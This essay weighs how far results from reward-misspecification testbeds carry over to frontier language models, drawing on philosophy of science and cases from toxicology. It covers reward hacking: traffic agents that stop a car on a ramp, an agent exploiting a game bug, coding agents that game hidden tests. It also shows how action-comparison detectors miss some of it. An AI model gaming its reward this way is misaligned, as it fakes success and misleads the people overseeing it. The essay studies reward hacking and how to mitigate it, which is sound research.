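# Extrapolating from model systems to target systems: the case of reward-misspecification testbeds

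## What is extrapolation from a model system, and why is it hard to justify?

Extrapolation is the inference that something found in one system also holds in another. Toxicologists feed a compound to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people, and economists try out auction rules in a laboratory before a government uses them to sell radio frequencies. The rats and the laboratory auctions are *model systems*, and the people and the government's sale are *target systems*. Researchers study model systems because experiments on the target would be unethical, too expensive or impossible. AI safety researchers now do much the same. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares building simplified AI systems to check whether a safety method works with trying medical treatments on mice with induced diseases.

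In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained programs to maximise a flawed score while recording a second score that measured what they actually wanted. They did this in simulators of road traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and with a language model. In each setting, training on the flawed score alone left the program worse than an ordinary baseline on the second score. A penalty for behaving too differently from the baseline prevented this, and the form of penalty they recommend worked better than the one language model developers commonly use.

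Suppose a company is training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable language models of its time, and its engineers read this result and wonder whether to switch penalties. They could switch right away, but afterwards they could track only the flawed score, because nobody has a measure of how well a model's answers serve the people who rely on them across all its uses. If the new penalty failed, the score might still look excellent.

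### Rewards, policies and validity

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the traffic simulator, a few automated cars drive among many human drivers, and the policy controls the automated cars. In a language model, the policy is the network, and the actions are the words it produces.

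The *proxy reward* is the number that training tries to increase, and the *true reward* is the number that expresses what the designers wanted. For traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues used average vehicle speed as the proxy and the negative of total commute time as the true reward. The proxy is sensible because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among human drivers. Language model developers also use a proxy in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward function to people's judgements of sample answers and then train the model against that function.

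*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or fail to improve it. This leaves the boundary vague, so Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking more precisely, relative to a base policy such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Hacking has occurred when a policy $\pi$ that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$, where $R$ is the true reward and $J$ its discounted average over time. The correlation condition excludes rewards such as the exact opposite of the true reward, which would also drive the true reward down if maximised, but which nobody would have picked as a proxy. The comparison with the base policy excludes policies that are merely mediocre.

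A *testbed* is an experimental setting in which both rewards are known, and a *simulator agent* is a small network that learns from scratch in a simulated task such as traffic control. Researchers can look in a testbed for the *onset point*, the model size, training step or distance from the starting policy at which hacking becomes established. If commute times fall for the first thousand rounds of training and then climb while average speed keeps rising, hacking sets in at about round one thousand. (On the stricter definition, it sets in later, once commutes are longer than they were under the base policy.) Researchers can also look for the effect of a *mitigation*, a change to training or monitoring, such as the penalty, meant to prevent, reduce or detect hacking.

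The vocabulary for judging such results comes from the social sciences. Donald Campbell, as Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, recounts, distinguished in 1957 between *internal validity*, whether the experimental stimulus made a difference in this particular instance, and *external validity*, to which other populations, settings and variables the effect extends. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, carry the distinction over to the training of AI models. They write $\psi$ for a training recipe, $a$ for a change to it and $y$ for an outcome, and define the effect of the change as

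$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi],$$

the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. Let $a$ be the new penalty and $y$ the true reward. Training enough traffic agents with and without the penalty, all else equal, secures internal validity. External validity concerns the gap between $\tau$ for the traffic agents' recipe and $\tau$ for the frontier model's, and no number of further traffic agents will measure that gap.

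The standard definitions of "external validity" are ambiguous, as Russo (2009) points out in *Comparative process tracing*. The term can refer to generalising from a sample to the population it was drawn from, or to generalising to populations and settings that nobody has studied. Ordinary statistics can support an inference from twenty traffic agents to all traffic agents with the same training, but not to a language model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends treating a single study as information about one specific configuration and stating what further evidence a wider claim would need.

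### Simple induction

The easiest rule for extrapolating from a model to its target is *simple induction*, which means assuming that what holds in the model also holds in the target unless there is reason to think otherwise. This is sometimes enough. Reiss gives the example of parachutes, whose effect is so large that it outweighs any differences between people's bones.

In medicine, the rule can mislead in both directions. Compactin, the first statin, had virtually no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company that discovered it largely gave up on it. The drug later lowered cholesterol significantly in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now commonly used to protect against heart disease. Rats are unusual because, according to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, their livers respond to the drug by making more of the enzyme it blocks, which cancels the effect.

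The antibody TGN1412 led to the opposite error. Monkeys had tolerated it, and the part of the receptor it binds to has exactly the same sequence in monkeys and humans. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had shown no adverse effect in monkeys. Within minutes, all six began to suffer a violent release of cytokines, the immune system's signalling molecules, and some never fully recovered, according to *Living in LALA land?*. One later explanation is that the monkey counterparts of the cells that drove the human reaction lack the receptor. The monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which *TGN1412*, a review of the affair, argues should have prompted more caution.

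The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the central book on the subject, that simple induction is inadequate. A relation between model and target is often not enough to justify extrapolation, and the rule offers no guidance once somebody suspects a difference. Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes an awkward consequence. Researchers in a new field know little about the model or the target, and therefore about how the two differ, so they have few reasons to block the inference. This makes extrapolation easiest where they know least. Under simple induction, a company would be justified in applying the traffic result to its language model if it had never studied how the model comes to exploit a reward, but not if it had studied this and found something odd.

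Being more exact about what counts as a reason against extrapolating doesn't help either. Reiss argues that if any difference blocks the inference, the rule never allows an inference, because there are always differences. If only a compelling reason blocks it, the rule allows many bad inferences. Rats and mice are close relatives, yet *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (LaFollette and Shanks 1995) cites figures on which tests for chemically induced cancer agree between them for only 70 per cent of substances. For most of the other 30 per cent, probably nobody had a compelling reason beforehand to expect the results to differ.

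Simple induction is easier to justify as a way of choosing what to try first, and LaFollette and Shanks, who are otherwise harsh critics of animal experiments, accept this use of animals. Pigs process 95 per cent of the compound phenol by one chemical route, so a researcher might reasonably guess that people do much the same. The human figure is only 12 per cent, but the wrong guess does little harm because a study of human metabolism reveals the error. A wrong guess about a frontier model's true reward could go uncorrected for a long time.

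### The extrapolator's circle

Justifying an extrapolation seems to require evidence that the model resembles the target in the causal respects that matter to the effect. Researchers can't make that comparison without knowing how the effect comes about in the target, and once they know that, they no longer need the model. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. LaFollette and Shanks had earlier raised the same objection to animal experiments, arguing that only tests on humans could confirm that the animal was similar enough, when the reason for using the animal was to avoid those tests.

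*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives an example in which experiments in population A show that X causes Y through an intermediate step, X → Z → Y. Before inferring that X also causes Y in population B, we would like to know that the same chain exists there. But if we have established that X leads to Z and Z leads to Y in B, we already know that X causes Y there and no longer need the experiments in A.

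The penalty faces a version of this problem. In Laidlaw and colleagues' theory, the amount of penalty needed depends on $r$, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. A weaker correlation requires a heavier penalty. Anyone can compute $r$ in a simulator, but computing it for a frontier model requires measurements of the true reward. These are needed only for the base policy's behaviour, however, and careful human judgement of a sample of answers might yield a tolerable estimate. That requires much less than knowing what training will do to the true reward, so the reasoning is not quite circular. The argument then rests mainly on a theorem and an estimate made on the target. The traffic experiment has the smaller role of showing that the approximate penalty engineers can actually compute behaves as the theorem leads one to expect.

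*What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) proposes speaking of a bind in this sort of case, one that comes in degrees. The closer the supplementary evidence comes to establishing the conclusion on its own, the less the original experiment matters.

Machine learning developers face this problem whenever they generalise from small models to large ones. König and colleagues point out that experiments on small models cannot by themselves show that a result will hold at a larger scale; somebody has to run experiments at that scale. People have done this successfully for some quantities. Developers can predict a large model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from much smaller models, in one case from models that used a thousandth of the computation. But several studies found that such predictions hold only as long as the composition of the training data stays the same.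 Developers can also measure the loss of the finished large model, so they can tell when a prediction has failed, whereas a failed prediction about the true reward may go unnoticed.

Even if researchers can partly escape the circle, both the experiment's result and its extrapolation to the target remain uncertain. Suppose, following Reiss, that the best direct study of the target would give a hypothesis probability $p$, that the experiment gives the corresponding hypothesis about the model probability $q$, and that the step from model to target is sound with probability $s$. Extrapolation is better than direct study only if $qs > p$. With $s = 0.85$, which Reiss considers very generous, and $p = 0.7$, $q$ must exceed about 0.82. Reiss takes this as one reason to start from the hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence would bear on it, with model experiments as one item among several.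 In reward hacking, however, $p$ is low where nobody can measure the true reward, so a shaky extrapolation may be the best method available but still be too weak to act on.

Steel thinks partial knowledge of the target might be enough to avoid the circle. He proposes comparative process tracing, which means comparing mechanisms in the model and the target at a few chosen stages.

### Four claims that one experiment might support

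How much knowledge of the target is enough depends on the conclusion. An experiment in a testbed might lead someone to any of four claims about a frontier model, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. *Possibility*: reward hacking can happen in it.
2. *Factor*: something, such as longer training, makes hacking more likely.
3. *Onset*: hacking sets in at a given model size, training step or distance from the starting policy.
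4. *Effect size*: a given mitigation reduces hacking by a given amount.

The ordering follows Khosrowi's general point that concluding that an intervention has some effect in the target requires weaker assumptions than concluding how large the effect is, and weaker assumptions need less evidence.

A possibility claim assumes only that training on the proxy can somehow produce behaviour on which the proxy and the true reward diverge. A factor claim assumes that the factor's effect has the same direction in both systems, which may not hold. In Khosrowi's example, supplementary teaching makes schooling more effective in one population but less effective in another, where classmates stigmatise the pupils who need the extra teaching.

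An onset claim requires the shape of the relationship and its numerical values to match in both systems, as well as its direction, and they must be measured in units that mean the same thing in each. A training step for a small traffic network has little in common with a training step for a language model. König and colleagues also point out that if an ability appears only above a certain scale, nobody can study it in models below that scale. Similarly, a testbed of small agents that never hack doesn't show where larger ones would begin to.

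Effect sizes depend on all this and on how much the target would hack without the mitigation. A penalty that cuts hacking from 40 per cent of episodes to 10 per cent in a simulator cannot cut it by 30 percentage points in a model that hacks in only 5 per cent. Observing the target is also of limited use when the claim concerns something that nobody has yet tried on it. In Khosrowi's example of free bed nets, we cannot tell from infection figures in a place that has never had nets whether people there would sleep under them or fish with them. A claim that a mitigation helps, with no figure attached, belongs further down, since it is a factor claim about something that makes hacking less likely. The engineers with the new penalty need to know at least that it helps, and they need numbers once they have to decide how large to make it.

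The circle is also a bigger problem for some claims than for others. Khosrowi observes that the more general a conclusion is, the more easily evidence about the target alone will support it. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues note that RLHF that goes on for too long ends in nonsensical answers, so nobody needs a traffic simulator to learn that language models can hack a reward. Direct evidence is hardest to get for effect sizes in frontier models. A testbed would be most useful there, but the same shortage of evidence makes it hard to show that the testbed is a suitable guide.

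## What did the simulator testbeds of reward misspecification find?

Laidlaw and colleagues took their traffic, pandemic and glucose settings from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). Researchers had already collected many examples of reward hacking, but few had studied when it begins. In one example, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to run from the seekers endlessly because nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. Pan and colleagues studied the onset of hacking by varying their agents' capabilities and recording both the proxy and true rewards. Others have since tried mitigations in the same simulators. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, corrects the proxy.

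The 2022 study predates ChatGPT, and its agents are tiny networks that use no language. But its results concern how reward hacking depends on model size and whether anyone can detect it without knowing the true reward. These are the kinds of results people would most like to extend to frontier models.

### Four environments and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic environment, simulated human drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The policy sets each automated car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and its neighbours in front and behind. In one road layout, an on-ramp joins a highway. In another, four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

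The COVID environment simulates an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Restrictions have five stages, and each day the policy tightens, relaxes or keeps them. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose environment, the policy doses insulin every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of doses and noisy glucose readings. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. The policy receives the raw pixels and picks one of 18 actions.

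Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these environments and sorted them into three types. A *misweighting* proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for the hard acceleration that raises carbon emissions. An *ontological* proxy measures the same concept by a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. A *scope* proxy measures over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

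For each proxy, they trained agents on the proxy alone and then scored them on the true reward.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall? | Abruptly with network size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
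| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost penalised too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

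True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly as the networks grew. It fell with only one of the four misweighted proxies, but with three of the four ontological proxies and the only proxy with an error of scope. This doesn't establish that wrong weights are generally the safer mistake, because nine cases are few and the types overlap. For example, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reuses the COVID simulator with a true reward that gives political cost a weight of 10 and a proxy that omits it. That omission could equally be called a misweighting, with the weight set to zero.

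### What the larger networks did

In the best-known result, from the highway merge, the proxy reward was average speed and the true reward included commute time. Smaller networks learned to merge the automated car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the cars on the highway kept their speed. Average speed rose because the highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but average commute time got much worse because the stopped car never arrived.

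A simplified calculation shows why stopping pays. Suppose $N$ cars travel on the highway at speed $v$, and letting one more car in would slow everyone to $v'$. Average speed is $v'$ if the car merges and $\frac{N}{N+1}v$ if it stands still, so stopping earns more proxy reward whenever

$$v' < \frac{N}{N+1}\,v.$$

With 20 cars on the highway, a slowdown of 5 per cent is enough. Standing still is easy, and even a very small network could produce it, so it is not obvious why only the larger networks learned to do it. Without an explanation, it is hard to guess what would correspond to network size in another system.

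In the COVID environment, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which is good for health and the economy. Many epidemiologists would presumably have preferred this policy, but it counts as a failure because the true reward includes political cost, and strict rules are unpopular while hospitals still have few patients.

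The glucose result depends even more on the choice of true reward. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues valued an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, yet the larger network's treatment was still more expensive. They took the point of view of a patient who can't afford it, with cost as the true reward and health as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues later swapped the two in the same simulator, training the agent on cost with health as the true reward. This led to severe hacking, with a true reward of about −599,000, compared with −72,600 for the baseline policy. Experimenters choose the true reward in a testbed, so how interesting a hacking result is depends on how reasonable their choice is.

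In Riverraid, greater capability did no harm. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's ordinary score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, though it did not increase with network size.

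### Varying the agents' capability

Pan and colleagues varied optimisation power, their term for the range of policies that training can effectively search. They did this mainly by changing the width and depth of the actor network, which chooses actions, and the critic network, which estimates future reward during training. The number of parameters (adjustable weights) varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. They use the term *phase transition* for a threshold at which the proxy reward rises rapidly, the true reward drops rapidly and the agent's behaviour changes in kind.

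Larger networks are not always more capable, so the researchers also varied three other things, each in one environment. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the misweighted proxy. Both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The table above lists the same proxy as harmless, presumably because the table records what happened as networks grew. Whether a proxy is safe can therefore depend on which kind of capability increases.

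The traffic experiment rounded the policy's accelerations to the nearest multiple of $\varepsilon$ and then made $\varepsilon$ smaller, giving the agent finer control. The COVID experiment tested more of the population at random, giving the agent better information. True reward fell in both, though only slightly in the COVID case, and proxy reward stayed about the same. These two results don't fit well with the idea that a more capable agent sacrifices true reward to gain proxy reward, since the agent gained hardly any. They would also be the most troublesome in practice, because someone watching only the proxy wouldn't notice the fall in true reward.

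Hacking occurred even though proxy and true reward were, in most cases, clearly positively correlated. To test whether the agents hacked only because the proxies were bad from the start, Pan and colleagues took two snapshots of a network, one from the first 1 per cent of training and one from the point of highest proxy reward, and computed the correlation over 30 runs of each. It was lower in the later snapshot but still high. Correlation did matter, because very highly correlated pairs of proxy and true reward produced no hacking and negatively correlated pairs produced the most.

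Average speed at the highway merge, the study's main example, was the only proxy with a negative correlation. This is compatible with the positive correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues found in the same simulator, because they measured moments of driving by a policy that imitates human drivers, while Pan and colleagues measured whole runs by networks in training.

### Detecting hacking without the true reward

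Pan and colleagues also built Polynomaly, a benchmark for detecting hacking. A detector receives a *trusted policy*, which humans have checked and found acceptable but not excellent, and must judge whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. Pan and colleagues used small and medium-sized networks as trusted policies because these had earned a reasonable true reward without hacking.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities $P$ with the probabilities $Q$ that the trusted policy would assign in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

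$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The other is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. A detector's score for a policy is either the mean of these differences over the run or their range. A large difference means that the trusted policy would have acted otherwise, which may be a sign of hacking.

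The results below are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing yields 50 per cent, and a perfect detector achieves 100 per cent.

| Subtask | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
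| Merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored under 60 per cent on at least one subtask, and none was best on every subtask. On the COVID policies, the detector based on the range did very well, while the one based on the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did worse than guessing. Someone choosing a detector for a new system would have little reason to prefer one over the others.

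The high scores are also less reliable than they look. The bottleneck subtask has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs. A score of 88.9 per cent means that the detector ordered 24 of them correctly, so one wrong label could change the score considerably. A single author assigned all the labels by comparing each policy's true reward with that of the others, and the benchmark leaves out the policies that this author found ambiguous. This relative standard may explain why most policies in both misweighting subtasks are labelled "problematic", even though one of the two misweighted traffic proxies did no harm as networks grew.

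Laidlaw and colleagues give a more basic reason for doubting detectors that compare actions, which is that small differences between actions can add up over time. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step eventually leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They recommend also comparing the situations that the policies lead to.

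### How much the study establishes about its own systems

Pan and colleagues had the true reward for every agent, so there is little doubt that training on a plausible proxy made some of these agents worse, and that larger networks often did worse than smaller ones. It is less certain that performance dropped abruptly as networks grew. If the 13 COVID policies in the benchmark were spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, each network would be almost 1.8 times as large as the one before, and a steep but smooth decline between two neighbours would look like a jump.

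Locating a threshold also requires several training runs at each network size, because identical training can end differently. Laidlaw and colleagues ran each setting five times. At one strength of their penalty in the traffic simulator, the median true reward was good, at −1,350, but the standard deviation was over 30,000, so at least one run must have scored far worse. Pan and colleagues averaged each policy's true reward over 5 to 32 simulator runs. That measures a given policy more precisely, but it doesn't show how a second network of the same size would have turned out.

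The networks were very small. The trusted policy in the merge example has a single hidden layer of four units. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic policy has four layers of 512 units, with about 0.8 million connections between those layers. By comparison, the language model they trained has 1.4 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

### What someone might want to transfer

Six results of the study would matter if they held for frontier models:

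1. An agent can hack a proxy even though it is positively correlated with the true reward.
2. Larger networks, longer training, finer control and better information tend to lower the true reward.
3. Replacing one quantity with another is more dangerous than getting the weights wrong.
4. The true reward falls abruptly, so trends among smaller models give no warning.
5. Hacking sets in at a particular network size or after a particular amount of training.
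6. Comparing a model's actions with those of a smaller, trusted model reveals hacking, with a certain accuracy.

The first is a possibility claim, and the second and third are factor claims. The fourth is about the shape of a relationship, and the fifth is about its onset point. The sixth combines a factor claim with an effect size.

Pan and colleagues themselves drew a conclusion of the second kind, suggesting that reward hacking would become more pronounced as developers used more resources. Evidence from language models since then is mixed, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, stronger models hacked less, though even the strongest hacked to some extent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), however,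 reports a size threshold in one coding environment, with substantial hacking at 7 billion parameters and more at 14 billion.

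## Can tracing mechanisms justify an extrapolation?

Size thresholds in a coding environment and a traffic simulator may have the same shape but different causes. The traffic result would be some guide to the coding result if the same causes produced both. Steel's comparative process tracing is based on this idea.

### The method step by step

Researchers first work out the mechanism in the model system. *Process tracing* means reconstructing the path from a cause to its final effect one stage at a time. For each stage, researchers ask what distinctive marks they would expect to find if that stage were operating, and preferably only then, and check whether the marks are there. Khosrowi writes such a chain, from exposure to a compound $C$ to cancer $Y$, as

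$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y.$$

They then compare the model with the target at the stages where the two are most likely to differ significantly. A difference is significant, in Steel's sense, if it affects whether the causal claim holds in the target. For example, how the liver breaks down a compound often affects whether the compound causes cancer, but the much larger size of a human liver compared with a rat's does not by itself. Researchers judge where significant differences are likely from what they know about related mechanisms in a wider class of organisms.

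Researchers don't need to compare every stage, because differences early in the chain matter only if they lead to differences later on. If every path from $C$ to $Y$ runs through $E$, then $E$ is a *bottleneck*, and comparing the model and target at $E$ covers everything upstream. If exposure changes $E$ in the target as it does in the model, then either the earlier stages are alike or their differences don't block the influence. If exposure leaves $E$ unchanged, something upstream is blocking the influence, and researchers don't need to find out what. But a comparison at $E$ doesn't test the last step from $E$ to $Y$, so Steel recommends comparing stages as close to the outcome as possible.

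*Models and mechanisms*, a paper that proposes the method for animal experiments, sets two challenges for any account of extrapolation. The account must explain how the inference can be justified despite causally relevant differences between model and target, and it must avoid the extrapolator's circle. Steel answers the second challenge by arguing that studies of the target need to establish only one or two links in the chain, while experiments on the model establish the rest.

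Steel also proves a theorem about when the inference is valid, which Russo summarises. Suppose that $C$ raises the risk of $Y$ in rats and that all the mechanisms connecting them push in the same direction. Some people may have a disrupting factor, which blocks every path from $C$ to $Y$. Even so, $C$ raises the risk in the human population if the share of people with an undisrupted mechanism is above zero. In a simplified version, let $f$ be that share and $\tau > 0$ the average effect among them. The average effect over everyone is then

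$$\bar{\tau} = f\,\tau + (1-f)\cdot 0 = f\,\tau,$$

which is positive for any $f > 0$. Its size depends on $f$ and $\tau$, and the theorem fixes neither, so it supports a factor claim and no more. If some paths pushed the other way, even the sign would be uncertain. This may be why the true reward of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents rose and then fell with longer training: practice could have improved both their flying and their exploitation of the proxy.

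### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by moulds that grow on crops. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) describes how its effects vary between species. Of rainbow trout given feed containing 8 parts per billion, 70 per cent had liver tumours twelve months later. Rats also developed liver cancer, in proportion to the dose. Swiss mice, a standard laboratory strain, had no tumours even at 150,000 parts per billion.

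Liver cancer was more common among people exposed to aflatoxin, but these populations also had high rates of hepatitis B, a leading cause of liver cancer. A trial that fed people aflatoxin would have been unethical. If humans resembled rats in their response to aflatoxin, it was probably causing some of the cancers, and if they resembled mice, the virus might have caused all of them. Simple induction couldn't settle the question, because a toxicologist could have used it to extrapolate from either animal.

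The liver processes aflatoxin in two phases. In phase I, enzymes oxidise it. One of the products is an unstable molecule called an epoxide, which binds to guanine, one of the four bases of DNA. The result is a *DNA adduct*, a piece of DNA with a foreign molecule attached. Adducts can cause mutations, and mutations in genes that control cell growth can cause cancer. In phase II, other enzymes attach a small molecule called glutathione to the epoxide, which makes it harmless.

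In Steel's account, which Trott quotes, phase I was similar in all three species, though faster in mice. Phase II was extremely effective at detoxifying aflatoxin in mice, but not in rats or humans. In rat liver cells, the epoxide bound to guanine, and adenine–thymine pairs replaced guanine–cytosine pairs in the DNA unusually often. The same kind of mutation appeared in human cells and bacteria in the laboratory. It also appeared in the activated oncogenes (genes that can drive tumour growth) of exposed rats, but not in those of unexposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse.

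The choice of which stage to compare matters a great deal. Eaton and colleagues report that mouse liver extracts make the dangerous epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat extracts and about five times as fast as human ones. Someone who compared the species only at this stage would have expected mice to be in the greatest danger.

More recent measurements complicate Steel's account of phase II. Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, gave liver cells from the three species the same concentrations of aflatoxin and followed the products for up to 24 hours. Mouse and rat cells attached glutathione to the epoxide to a similar extent, but human cells didn't attach any. Gerdemann and colleagues conclude that phase I also contributes strongly to detoxification, because some of its reactions turn aflatoxin into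 less toxic products. The review *Aflatoxin B1* nevertheless cites the same experiment to support the older view that efficient use of glutathione protects mice.

| Stage | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxide formation in liver extracts, relative to human | about 5 | about 3 | 1 |
| Glutathione attachment in liver cells | Yes | Similar to mouse | None |
| DNA adducts in liver cells | Fewer than in rat cells, with fast repair | Most | Fewer than in rat cells |
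| Liver cancer | None in adult Swiss mice | Yes, depending on dose | More common among exposed people |

If these measurements are right, a comparison at the glutathione stage would group rats with mice and leave humans on their own. The comparison of adducts still separates rats from mice, and this supports Steel's preference for downstream stages. His conclusion about rats and mice can stand even if his explanation of the difference between them has to change. (Cells in a dish are an imperfect guide to either, since, as Eaton and colleagues caution, the activity of their genes can change substantially once they are outside the liver.)

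The case also shows that the direction of an effect is much easier to extrapolate than its size. Steel notes that cultured human cells contained substantially more adducts than rat cells did in living animals. Trott takes this to suggest that the effect in rats might be a lower bound for the effect in humans, but adds that a sceptic would want to compare cultured cells with cultured cells. Gerdemann and colleagues made that comparison and found the most adducts in the rat cells, so the lower bound is no longer supported. The claim that aflatoxin causes cancer in people is much better supported. Eaton (2026), in *Introduction to the Toxins Special Edition Honoring Dr. John D. Groopman*, calls aflatoxin one of the most potent human carcinogens ever identified.

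A countermeasure that works in the model may fail in the target even if the harm has the same cause in both. A drug that protects rats by speeding up the attachment of glutathione might do little for people if their liver cells hardly use this route, even though aflatoxin damages DNA in both species. Similarity at a downstream stage can justify extending a claim about the original cause, but an intervention that acts further upstream works only if the stage it acts on is also similar. Similarly, a testbed could correctly show that training on a flawed reward leads to hacking and still be a poor guide to which mitigation prevents it.

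### Is this more than analogy?

The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala had argued that the claim that an experiment applies to a target is itself an empirical hypothesis. According to Russo, Steel objected that this account didn't specify where and how to compare mechanisms, and so left the problem of the circle unsolved. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, praises Steel's method as the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but sees it as similar in spirit to older accounts that treat extrapolation as argument by analogy, in which two systems that are alike in several respects are inferred to be probably alike in another. He thinks Steel's method improves on those accounts in its analytical detail.

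Steel has conceded that comparative process tracing is a form of analogical reasoning. This does little to weaken his account, which relies mostly on the details of the mechanism. Rats and mice resemble people in nearly all the same ways, so counting similarities could not have given a reason to choose one over the other. Tracing the mechanism gives a reason to look at DNA adducts and to ignore fur, diet and most of the anatomy.

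Guala also suggests that some extrapolations may need no process tracing, and medicine has plausible examples. Russo points out that people routinely apply the results of randomised trials to larger populations without considering mechanisms.

The best reply to Guala is that extrapolating without tracing mechanisms works until the target population differs in a way that matters. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, discuss benoxaprofen, a drug that proved effective in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients. Doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail elderly people have reduced liver function. Guala may well be right that successful extrapolations often involve no tracing, but someone who hasn't thought about the mechanism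 will struggle to predict which ones will succeed.

### Incomplete and misleading mechanisms

Benoxaprofen is one of the few cases in which Howick and colleagues think knowledge of mechanisms would have helped; they generally consider such knowledge too incomplete to rely on. For example, doctors once gave antiarrhythmic drugs to heart attack patients because the drugs reduced extra heartbeats, which doctors believed could lead to sudden death. But the drugs also activated a mechanism that nobody suspected. In a trial that randomly assigned 1,827 patients to one of these drugs or a placebo, 4.5 per cent of those on encainide or flecainide had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest after ten months, compared with 1.2 per cent of those on the placebo.

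This example is less damaging to Steel than it looks. Howick and colleagues describe the case for the drugs as an inference from fewer extra heartbeats to fewer deaths. Comparative process tracing, by contrast, starts with an experiment that measures the final outcome in the model, and uses knowledge of the mechanism only to decide whether the result carries over. An experiment in a suitable animal might have revealed the extra deaths.

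However, Howick and colleagues also raise a harder question about how anyone could know that a supposed bottleneck has no way around it. For example, comparing the binding site of the antibody TGN1412 in monkeys and humans could not have revealed a second route through other human cells. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recommends testing several species that differ from one another and investigating any disagreement, which may point to a mechanism that adds to or masks the expected effect. This reduces the risk, but it can still miss a mechanism found only in humans.

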